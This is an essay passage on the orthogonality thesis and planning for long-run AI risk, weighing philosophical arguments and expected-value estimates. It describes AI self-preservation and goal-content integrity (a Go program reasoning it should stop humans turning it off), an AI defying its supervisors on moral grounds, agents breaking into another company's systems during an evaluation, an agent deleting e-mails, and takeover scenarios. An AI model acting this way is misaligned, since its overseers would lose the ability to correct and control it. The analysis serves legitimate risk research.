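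"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He deliberately avoids the word "rationality", which some philosophers use for something more than this skill. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he were very good at arranging to have all his pain on Tuesdays.

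*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a short argument by Yudkowsky for the thesis. If a machine can predict how many paperclips each available action would lead to, someone can turn it into a paperclip maximiser by connecting it to a device that carries out the action with the highest number. The predictions don't favour either goal, since someone who hated paperclips could use them to pick the action with the lowest number.

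This is a good argument that the idea is coherent, but, as the same paper points out, it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly limits the thesis to the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Anyone who says that a dangerous superintelligence is incoherent has to refute even this limited claim.

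### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon took a subtler approach. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument that AI is an *existential risk*, a threat to humanity's survival, as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
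3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". The first premise is about *general intelligence*, the human kind and more of it, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The second is about *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding means to a given goal without assessing the goal. Because the argument uses the word in two senses, its conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They summarised the problem in a small table, in which the question marks are theirs.

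| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

One way to repair the argument is to use general intelligence in both premises, but Müller and Cannon think the second premise would then need substantial new support. People can reflect on their goals and change them. A man brought up to count grains of sand could ask himself whether it was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an intellect far beyond his couldn't do the same.

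The other way is to use instrumental intelligence in both. Game-playing programs already have a superhuman amount of it within their games without threatening anyone. A chess machine could become dangerous only if it considered things outside the game, such as its need for electricity. Müller and Cannon call the range of things an agent treats as relevant its *frame*. They compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier finds good ways to follow his orders, and his problem hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, and that it could then also question its goals.

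Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who warn about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and perhaps that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. But they don't expect it to think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing a human hurts them and should be avoided. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out so much would have the first two thoughts but not the others, and call the distinction arbitrary.

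They are right that a machine able to outmatch its overseers has to widen its frame, since the overseers can change the rules of the contest. But their own example suggests that an agent can widen its frame however far and still judge everything by one final goal. The general who gives up a battle to win the war can do so superbly without ever asking whether the war is just. Similarly, all the thoughts that the Go program is supposed to have are useful for winning at Go.

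The ideal agent AIXI is an extreme case. It would predict what moral philosophers will say whenever that affected its rewards but, as Müller and Cannon note, it cannot revise what it counts as a reward. They take this as a sign that its intelligence is merely instrumental. But an agent that can model everything computable is hardly narrow. Nobody can build AIXI, but that doesn't matter when the question is whether the idea makes sense.

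### Häggström's reply and goal preservation

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He considered each of the four reasons Müller and Cannon had listed that someone might give for thinking a superintelligence would not abandon a bad goal.

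| Suggestion | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It could not reflect on its goals | False by definition, since a superintelligence can do whatever people can |
| It could reflect but would not | Uncertain, and perhaps dependent on its design |
| It would reflect but never revise its final goal | Nearly right, apart from some special situations |
| It would revise its goal but not act on the new one | Ruled out, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts towards |

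Most of his case depends on the third answer. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still judges by the number of paperclips, and switching would almost certainly mean fewer of them. It therefore keeps its goal, even though it fully understands the alternative.

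Bostrom called an agent's tendency to protect its present goals *goal-content integrity*. An agent has a reason to protect its goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. People behave like this too. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if it would make their lives easier.

There are exceptions, in which an agent changes its goal because the change serves the old one. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip it can find, unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor also promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser agrees, so it does. In Bostrom's example, an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it.

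Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine. In the weak sense, the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and in the strong sense, it can also come to accept it. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but a more intelligent person is less likely to accept that it is. The Go program could likewise consider whether some things matter more than winning. If this means that some things matter more to people, the program will agree and keep playing. If it means that they matter more by the program's own standard, the program will correctly reject it. Rejecting the claim could be a failure of intelligence only if some things matter more regardless of anyone's standard.

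The goal-preservation argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes an agent with one definite final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal can't have been simply to maximise paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, since it assumes that such stable goals are possible. The answer also doesn't show whether a machine people actually build will have such a goal.

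*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a related doubt about self-preservation. Something that serves one of an agent's goals does not necessarily serve its goals taken together. The same is true of keeping a goal unchanged. A system that wants to make paperclips and also to keep its makers' trust might do better overall by letting them change the paperclip goal.

This also explains the human cases Müller and Cannon rely on. A woman who gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse probably cared about animal suffering before she went. People have many goals, often vague ones, and judge some by others. A machine with many goals might revise them in the same way, but the result would depend on what it already cared about.

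### Whether moral insight would move a machine

What remains of the charge is the idea that moral truth could change a machine's goals whatever they were at the start. Häggström accepts that most of his argument would then fail, but points out that this takes three things at once, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

1. Objective moral truths exist, which is *moral realism*.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
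3. Any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them, which is a strong form of *moral internalism*.

Human cases are weak evidence for or against moral realism. Widespread agreement that cruelty is wrong could come from a moral truth that people recognize or from instincts they share, and moral disagreement could mean that there is no truth or that someone is mistaken.

*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Leonard Dung's summary of a 2024 paper, recounts Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. This suggests a loose connection between intelligence and moral judgement. But many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues and relatives, so they hardly needed exceptional insight to oppose the Nazis. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark,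 who both won the Nobel Prize in physics, were committed Nazis. Many people like them would refute the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent is moral, unless its defenders set the threshold for sufficient intelligence above every human.

Some people seem to know what is right and don't do it, which is a problem for the third claim. A smoker may sincerely believe she owes it to her children to quit, and still light another cigarette. Häggström mentions a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next dose. Some psychopaths can say correctly which acts are wrong but show no reluctance to commit them.

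The usual forms of internalism are consistent with the smoker's behaviour, because they require a judgement to provide some motivation but not enough to override other desires. This makes internalism much less reassuring, since a machine could have some moral motivation and a stronger desire for something else. Many internalists also hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

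In the paper, Dung assumes the strong version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. He asks us to imagine an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who publishes excellent papers and gives good advice but feels no inclination to behave well. Strong internalists don't deny that such a professor could exist. They say that she isn't really making moral judgements, perhaps because she uses the word "wrong" only for what other people call wrong. They would say the same of a machine that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism therefore affects how we describe such a machine, but doesn't rule out its existence.

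In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, 65 percent of those who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same group, 41 percent favoured internalism and 45 percent favoured the opposite view. If opinions on the two questions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

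#### Values that come with intelligence

A more promising idea is that intelligence and good values grow together, even if logic doesn't require it. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, pointed to evidence that psychopaths have other cognitive deficits. He suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. If so, an engineer could not easily remove the moral ability without damaging the other.

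Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from having moral goals. That is fair, but Railton's word "responsive" could cover both. If it does, the dispute is about how minds develop, and definitions can't settle it. Even then, Railton's hypothesis would make a morally decent superintelligence likely but not inevitable.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to expect an evolved intelligence to have values, but those values need not be good for anyone else. A leopard's intelligence, for example, serves its needs by helping it hunt antelope.

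In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Fox and Shulman considered three ways in which intelligence might improve a machine's behaviour. The machine might find that kindness serves its own goals, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for them. The first is especially unreliable when the machine is strategically superior, since kindness is most useful when the other party can return a favour or punish a betrayal.

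Dung finds some evidence for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for certain results. They can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, even a meaningless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung admits that this may not hold for broad abilities. Perhaps only certain kinds of reward can produce a system that handles a wide range of difficult real-world tasks, and those rewards would limit its possible goals.

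### What the charge would have to prove

Some recent writers object to the orthogonality thesis's definition of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that treating intelligence as purely instrumental is a choice that reflects values, and that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could count as intelligence too. It could, but a new definition doesn't change which machines people can build. A paperclip maximiser that no longer counted as intelligent would be just as good at getting past its overseers. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps the narrow definition of intelligence as the ability to pursue a goal, and uses "wisdom" for the ability to judge whether to pursue it at all. On its account, designers who want a wise system have to add the wisdom themselves.

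One version of the incoherence charge holds, but only because of how it defines "full comprehension". If the term includes grasping moral truths in a way that decisively motivates whoever grasps them, then a fully comprehending system could not knowingly do wrong. Bostrom anticipated this version in 2012, noting that an agent might lack whatever faculty such insight requires and still be superb at predicting and planning. Such an agent would be just as dangerous to its overseers, even though its comprehension would count as incomplete under this definition.

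To show that the danger itself is impossible, a defender of the charge would have to prove four things:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. No system can become good enough at planning and persuasion to outmatch its overseers without grasping them.
3. Grasping them produces a motive that overrides every other goal.
4. Those truths forbid the system to act against its overseers.

Nobody has proved any of these. The second looks especially hard to prove, because to predict and manipulate people, a system needs to know only what they believe about right and wrong, just as a con man relies on his victims' sense of obligation without sharing it.

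The fourth possibility, that a system might oppose its overseers for moral reasons, gets too little attention. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry that the true morality might be to maximise pleasure, in which case a perfectly moral machine might replace humans with matter arranged to experience pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon say that some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. In a more ordinary case, a company might order its AI system to help conceal a fraud, and a system that understood and cared about the victims could have good reason to work against its supervisors. *Unsocial Intelligence* looks forward to agents that can dissent about final goals. Such an agent could reject a bad goal, or a good one if its judgement was poor.

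A defender could argue only that these claims are fairly likely to be true. Häggström observes that this would lower the risk without removing it. Someone whose original estimate of the risk ignored this possibility, and who now gives the four claims a 20 percent chance of all being true, should lower that estimate by at most a fifth, even if they think the four together would remove the danger entirely.

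Häggström also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. A system that keeps revising its goals might eventually settle on one of a limited number of stable sets of values, some much better for people than others. Reflection would then change the system's values, but which set it reached would depend on the goals it started with.

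## What the answer changes in long-run risk planning

The people who choose an AI system's starting goals, permissions and release date can't wait for philosophers to agree on what machines could become. How much they should prepare for long-run risks depends partly on how far they trust the arguments that those risks don't exist.

### How far to trust an impossibility argument

Suppose a scientific report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this is only the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe, A the claim that the argument is sound, and ¬A the claim that it isn't. Then

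P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

For an argument that the catastrophe is impossible, P(X | A) is zero, so only the second term remains. Take someone who has 70 percent trust in a proof that no machine could both understand the world and outmatch its overseers, and who would put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if the proof failed. That person still faces a risk of

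0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03,

or 3 percent. If preparation would remove a fifth of this risk, it is worth up to 0.6 percent of the loss at stake, which for a loss of £1 trillion would be £6 billion. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured any of them. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Trust in the proof | Risk if the proof fails | Share of the risk that preparation removes | Risk without preparation | Most that preparation is worth, as a share of the loss |
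|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 3 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 1 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 99 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 70 percent | 1 percent | 20 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.06 percent |
| 70 percent | 10 percent | 2 percent | 3 percent | 0.06 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.0002 percent |

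The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 3,000, though a reasonable person could hold either set of opinions. Trust in the proof is only one of three equally important numbers, so someone who doubts that preparation would achieve much has as good a reason to spend little on it as someone who trusts the proof.

Small doubts about each step of a long argument add up, so 70 percent confidence in a proof is not as low as it may sound. Someone who is 95 percent sure of each of Landgrebe and Smith's five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77 percent sure that all five hold (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). Physicists have the same problem even with much firmer premises. One safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had about 30 steps and put the yearly risk of disaster below two in a billion. Ord and colleagues calculated that even a 1-in-10,000 chance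 of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument.

The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument for its safety. Physicists were reassured because natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so a flawed safety argument does not by itself mean that there is a danger.

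Using zero in the calculation also requires a proof about what machines can do. Even if Searle is right about comprehension, a machine's plans would be no less dangerous, so someone who put the risk at 10 percent before accepting his argument should still put it at 10 percent afterwards. Accepting Landgrebe and Smith's argument would lower the estimate, because it concerns what machines can do.

Independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt. Physicists who studied the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay. They also argued that if dangerous black holes could last, cosmic rays would already have made some, which would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the proof has a 70 percent chance of being sound, and a second, independent argument against the combination has a 50 percent chance, the chance that both fail is 15 percent.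 The second argument would then reduce the risk from 3 to 1.5 percent. But Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem and Landgrebe and Smith's argument are not fully independent. Both concern reproducing a human mind, so neither would rule out a machine that outmatched people by other means.

The formula also applies to people who are certain of disaster. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) records an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that keeping a superintelligence under control forever is like building a perpetual motion machine. Someone who has 70 percent trust in an argument that catastrophe is certain, and would otherwise estimate the risk at 10 percent, should put it at 73 percent. That is a terrible risk, but it leaves a good deal of room for efforts to prevent the catastrophe.

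### Small chances of enormous losses

Philosophers call the best-known objection to this kind of reasoning *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with so much money that handing it over looks like a good bet, even if the chance that he is honest is one in a trillion. If planners settle every decision by multiplying probabilities by losses, they will give the budget to whoever describes the biggest disaster.

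*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true, but a claimed probability isn't evidence. Someone who writes 10 percent instead of 0.01 percent merely because they can't rule it out makes the case for preparation a thousand times stronger without learning anything. The paper's better point is that people who manage risks routinely have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, and they can't avoid this by doing nothing, because doing nothing is also a choice.

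Ord and colleagues considered whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They replied that there is no plausible way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. With AI they don't cancel as neatly, because people can describe in some detail how a system might get past its overseers. But preparation can also do harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that safe and powerful AI could help to prevent other catastrophes. If a delay removed 0.6 percentage points of risk from AI but added 0.6 points from pandemics that better AI would have stopped, the total risk would be unchanged.

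The size of the loss is a bigger problem for planning than the probabilities. Multiplying the probability in the most sceptical row of the table by the roughly 8 billion people alive today gives an expected loss of 16,000 lives, which would justify a serious but limited effort. If the loss also includes 10^16 people who might live in the future, the same row gives 20 billion lives. Almost any measure would then be justified, however much one trusted the proof, so the calculation would not help in making a decision.

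The philosopher Richard Chappell suggested that when a mugger promises an enormous payoff, the size of the promise is a sign that the chance of his keeping it is proportionately negligible. Chappell finds the enormous stakes of preventing human extinction much more credible than the mugger's promise, but accepts that others may disagree. So the dispute depends on the evidence about each risk.

The arithmetic is safer for comparing measures than for justifying unlimited spending. Müller and Cannon concluded that the standard argument for existential risk from AI is unsound, but added that they might be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake. A small probability of catastrophe is enough to justify a few research salaries, but closing down an industry would require a much larger one.

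### What each answer would have people prepare for

Planners need to know whether and when a dangerous system could arrive. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, agree about the current state of the technology and regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

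Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and speakers often leave their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer about two-fifths of the definitions used as premises. But if the pattern holds more widely, good evidence about speed would change many people's plans, and few would change theirs because the meaning of "comprehension" had been settled.

#### If the combination is impossible

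Dennett's concerns belong here too, because a planner can treat a machine that nobody will build like one that nobody could build. In the Brooklyn debate, Dennett said that long before superintelligence arrived, people could depend so heavily on lesser machines that they would become "fragile and brittle". He called this "the GPS problem magnified". People who always follow a satellite navigator lose the ability to read a map, and hardly anyone can work out a square root by hand now that calculators have a button for it. Losing the ability to calculate square roots does little harm, but a software failure on a busy night would do more if ambulance dispatchers had relied on the software for ten years.

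Dennett worried even more that people would, for the best of reasons, hand major decisions to systems that are only very good tools. He thought designers encouraged this by making AI seem superficially human, which misleads people about how much it understands. He expected the care of old people to be a large market for such products. People might also trust a system with a decision because it had defined the relevant concepts correctly, and the "potemkin" experiments suggest that it could still fail to apply them.

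Müller and Cannon don't claim that superintelligence is impossible, but if orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, they expect the main problem to be very capable systems that people design or use badly, perhaps with catastrophic results. Planning for this would therefore include regular practice at working without the systems, honest descriptions of what the systems get wrong, restrictions on dangerous uses, and a named person who is accountable for each important decision.

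Dependence could go much further than lost skills. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control of large systems it relies on, such as the economy, politics or culture. People could hand over one task at a time, each for a good reason, until they could no longer take them back, without any single machine having to outmanoeuvre anyone.

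#### If it is possible but distant

Anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts about rapid self-improvement may expect a long wait before an AI can outmatch its overseers. That makes early research more attractive, since some of it takes decades and more money can't speed it up much. But early research can also focus on the wrong kind of system. A safety researcher who accepted Bostrom's 1998 view that backpropagation would not scale might have spent ten years studying systems nobody went on to build. The safest early investments are in research that depends least on how an AI is designed. One example is working out how to check a random sample of a system's actions.

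A long wait also makes it valuable to keep options open. Suppose that putting an AI system in charge of an electricity grid brings a benefit of 10 units, with a 5 percent chance that it instead causes a loss of 100. If the change is irreversible, its expected value is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

If the company also spends 1 unit on keeping the manual controls, and can always return to them before any harm occurs, the value is

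0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

The manual controls are worth 4 units more than they cost. If the operators catch the trouble in time in only half of cases, the value falls to 6, which is still better than having no manual controls. If nobody remembers how to use the controls, the value falls below 4.5, because the company has paid for something its operators can't use.

#### If it is near

If an AI that both understands the world and outmatches its overseers is only a few years away, research that takes ten years will come too late unless somebody slows development, which is the argument for pacing. Outside checks also become urgent, because a company racing its rivals has a strong reason to judge its own systems leniently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident is a good reason to improve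 containment at once, regardless of how much the agents understood.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) start with an argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity might still survive, and find four main ways.

| Survival story | What goes right | Main difficulty | What it asks of people |
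|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | Rapid recent progress, with plenty of money and talent | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Everyone has to agree, and each party gains by continuing | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Conflict over scarce resources and over human attempts at control | Cooperate with AI systems, so that they are content to coexist |
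| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards | Prevent accidents and monitor systems closely |

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. The probability of destruction is the product of the four layers' chances of failure, each calculated *given that the previous layers have failed*. The 10 percent risk used earlier for the case where an impossibility proof fails is roughly what results if each of the other three layers then fails 46 percent of the time (0.46³). If the technical barrier has a 30 percent chance of failing, the total risk is 0.3 × 0.46³, or about 3 percent. Anyone who disagrees with the 10 percent figure can say which layer they think is stronger or weaker.

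Safeguards may also fail together. If a race between countries caused a ban to fail, it would probably also leave less time for safety testing. Someone who estimated each safeguard's chance of failure separately, assuming calm conditions, would therefore underestimate the total risk.

A proof that an AI can't both genuinely understand the world and outmatch its overseers would not establish a technical plateau in Cappelen and colleagues' sense, because they require a barrier that would also stop terrorists from using AI to destroy humanity. They add that the danger may not need superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be enough. Someone who had only the narrower proof would therefore be badly advised to do as little as a technical plateau would allow.

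A cultural plateau would be hard to design, let alone enforce. Governments could allow existing systems and ban anything more powerful, but the line between them would be blurred. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer but would mean giving up far more, and a ban on programming languages would be more extreme still. Cappelen and colleagues suggest treaties like those on chemical weapons, taboos like the one on human cloning, and monitoring of the specialised chips that developers use to train large models. Monitoring chips is the most promising of these, since the chips are scarce and very hard to make. But Cappelen and colleagues want the ban to last for thousands of years, and the incentives that Chalmers described to Dennett would work against it throughout that time.

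Their case depends heavily on that long period. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 3 percent over 30 years and about 95 percent over 3,000. Someone planning for the next few decades can accept every difficulty in the table and still reach a much lower estimate. Cappelen and colleagues relied on the long period when they replied to a critic, Rory Svarc, noting that over thousands of years even nation-states pose a serious risk of causing extinction.

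They also hope to shift the burden of proof onto people who doubt the danger. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then reasoning about what might save it. This is useful because optimists must then say what they are counting on. But it doesn't show how likely any survival story is, and someone who starts by assuming survival should reach the same probability from the same evidence.

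### Catastrophe with neither property

Some people think a catastrophe could happen even if no machine either understood the world or outmatched its overseers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argued in 2020 that AI needn't be human-level, general or superintelligent to threaten humanity's existence. If that is right, even proof that no AI could do both would remove only part of the risk.

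The forum post *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that most stories of AI takeover overestimate humans by making them reasonably competent, so the AI has to be brilliant to win. The post imagines a system that is only slightly better than people in the relevant fields and can't improve itself quickly. The system slowly develops a dangerous virus with the help of human sympathisers, partly in public, while the people who could stop it are busy, unconvinced or involved themselves.

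The post recounts, as evidence of carelessness, a programming error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and found out only after training had finished. In another case, an AI agent began deleting the e-mails of a director of alignment at Meta, who had to run to her computer to stop it. An earlier post, *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, ranked possible disasters by how embarrassing it would be to let them happen, and noted that people sometimes fail even easy problems on the first try.

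These stories show that able people make silly mistakes with AI, but they are weak evidence about extinction. People noticed and fixed both errors, and neither was close to a disaster. A reader of the post on low-competence failures objected that, without rapid self-improvement, an AI is much less likely to kill everyone. Many disasters would leave survivors but stop chip factories and research laboratories, which could end the AI development that caused the disaster. Another reader hoped that a damaging near miss would make organisations more careful. The post is therefore more convincing about catastrophe than about extinction.

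The virus scenario still involves some strategic superiority. A system that plans and persuades better than a distracted committee is strategically superior to that committee, even if a competent one would have stopped it. The system would need no superiority only if its overseers weren't watching at all. The scenario mostly shows that a system might need very little.

People can also supply the strategy themselves. The people who built Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, chose its target. A group with a very capable AI system could do the same on a larger scale, deciding when to act and when to hide while the system did the technical work. Together they might outmatch everyone else, even though the system could not do so alone. This danger could come earlier than an independent AI strategist because it requires less of the system. It is also more familiar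 to the police, since the people involved have to communicate, find money and gain access to the system.

The claim that a catastrophe requires neither understanding nor the ability to outmatch overseers is correct. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. The system understood nothing and had no strategy, yet if he had trusted it, it might have helped to start a nuclear war. The incident also supports Dennett's concern about lost skills, because it helped that Petrov could still judge the machine's report for himself.

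### Measures that work under more than one answer

Since nobody knows which answer is right, it makes sense to begin with the measures that would be useful under all of them.

| Measure | If impossible | If possible but distant | If near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising without AI tools and keeping manual controls | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Giving each system only the access it needs | Useful | Useful | Useful |
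| Restricting dangerous uses by people | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Independent checks inside AI companies | Useful | Useful | Urgent |
| Testing whether decision-makers understand their decisions | Useful | Useful | Urgent |
| Research on controlling systems that outmatch people | Mostly wasted | Most useful | Useful if fast enough |
| Slowing the most advanced development | Costly, with some benefit against misuse | Probably too early | Most useful |

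*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that anyone who decides to train or deploy an advanced AI system should have to show that they understand what they are deciding. This would apply to companies that use such systems as well as those that develop them. Organisations already write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Writing a good one used to show that somebody understood the system. Now someone in a hurry can use an AI tool to produce a coherent safety case that nobody has properly understood, so Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" could apply to the overseers' own documents.

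Barrett and colleagues list four things a decision-maker must understand: the decision, the reasons for framing it that way, the system in its surroundings, and the case for its safety. For each of these, the person should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which gives twenty combinations to test. They must also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. This approach is close to the ability account of comprehension, applied to people. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They showed that suitable tests could be written, but have not yet given them to any decision-makers. A manager might rehearse for such tests, so the tests would need questions nobody could have prepared for.

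In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Embedded evaluators would be useful whatever the answer, because evaluators who can find a scheming system can also find an unreliable one that its makers trust too much. Coordination on pace is valuable mainly if an AI that both understands the world and outmatches its overseers is near. Global cooperation is also most urgent in that case, but treaties take years to negotiate, which is a reason to begin even if the danger is distant.

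A measure that helps only if one answer is true can still be worth taking if it is cheap enough. Suppose someone sees a 20 percent chance that the combination is near and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it is, and thinks a slowdown would halve that risk. The slowdown is worth up to 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent of the loss at stake. If the chance that the combination is near is only 2 percent, the figure falls to 0.1 percent. The salaries of a few embedded evaluators would be easy to justify on either estimate, while a long worldwide halt might be worth its cost only on the higher one.
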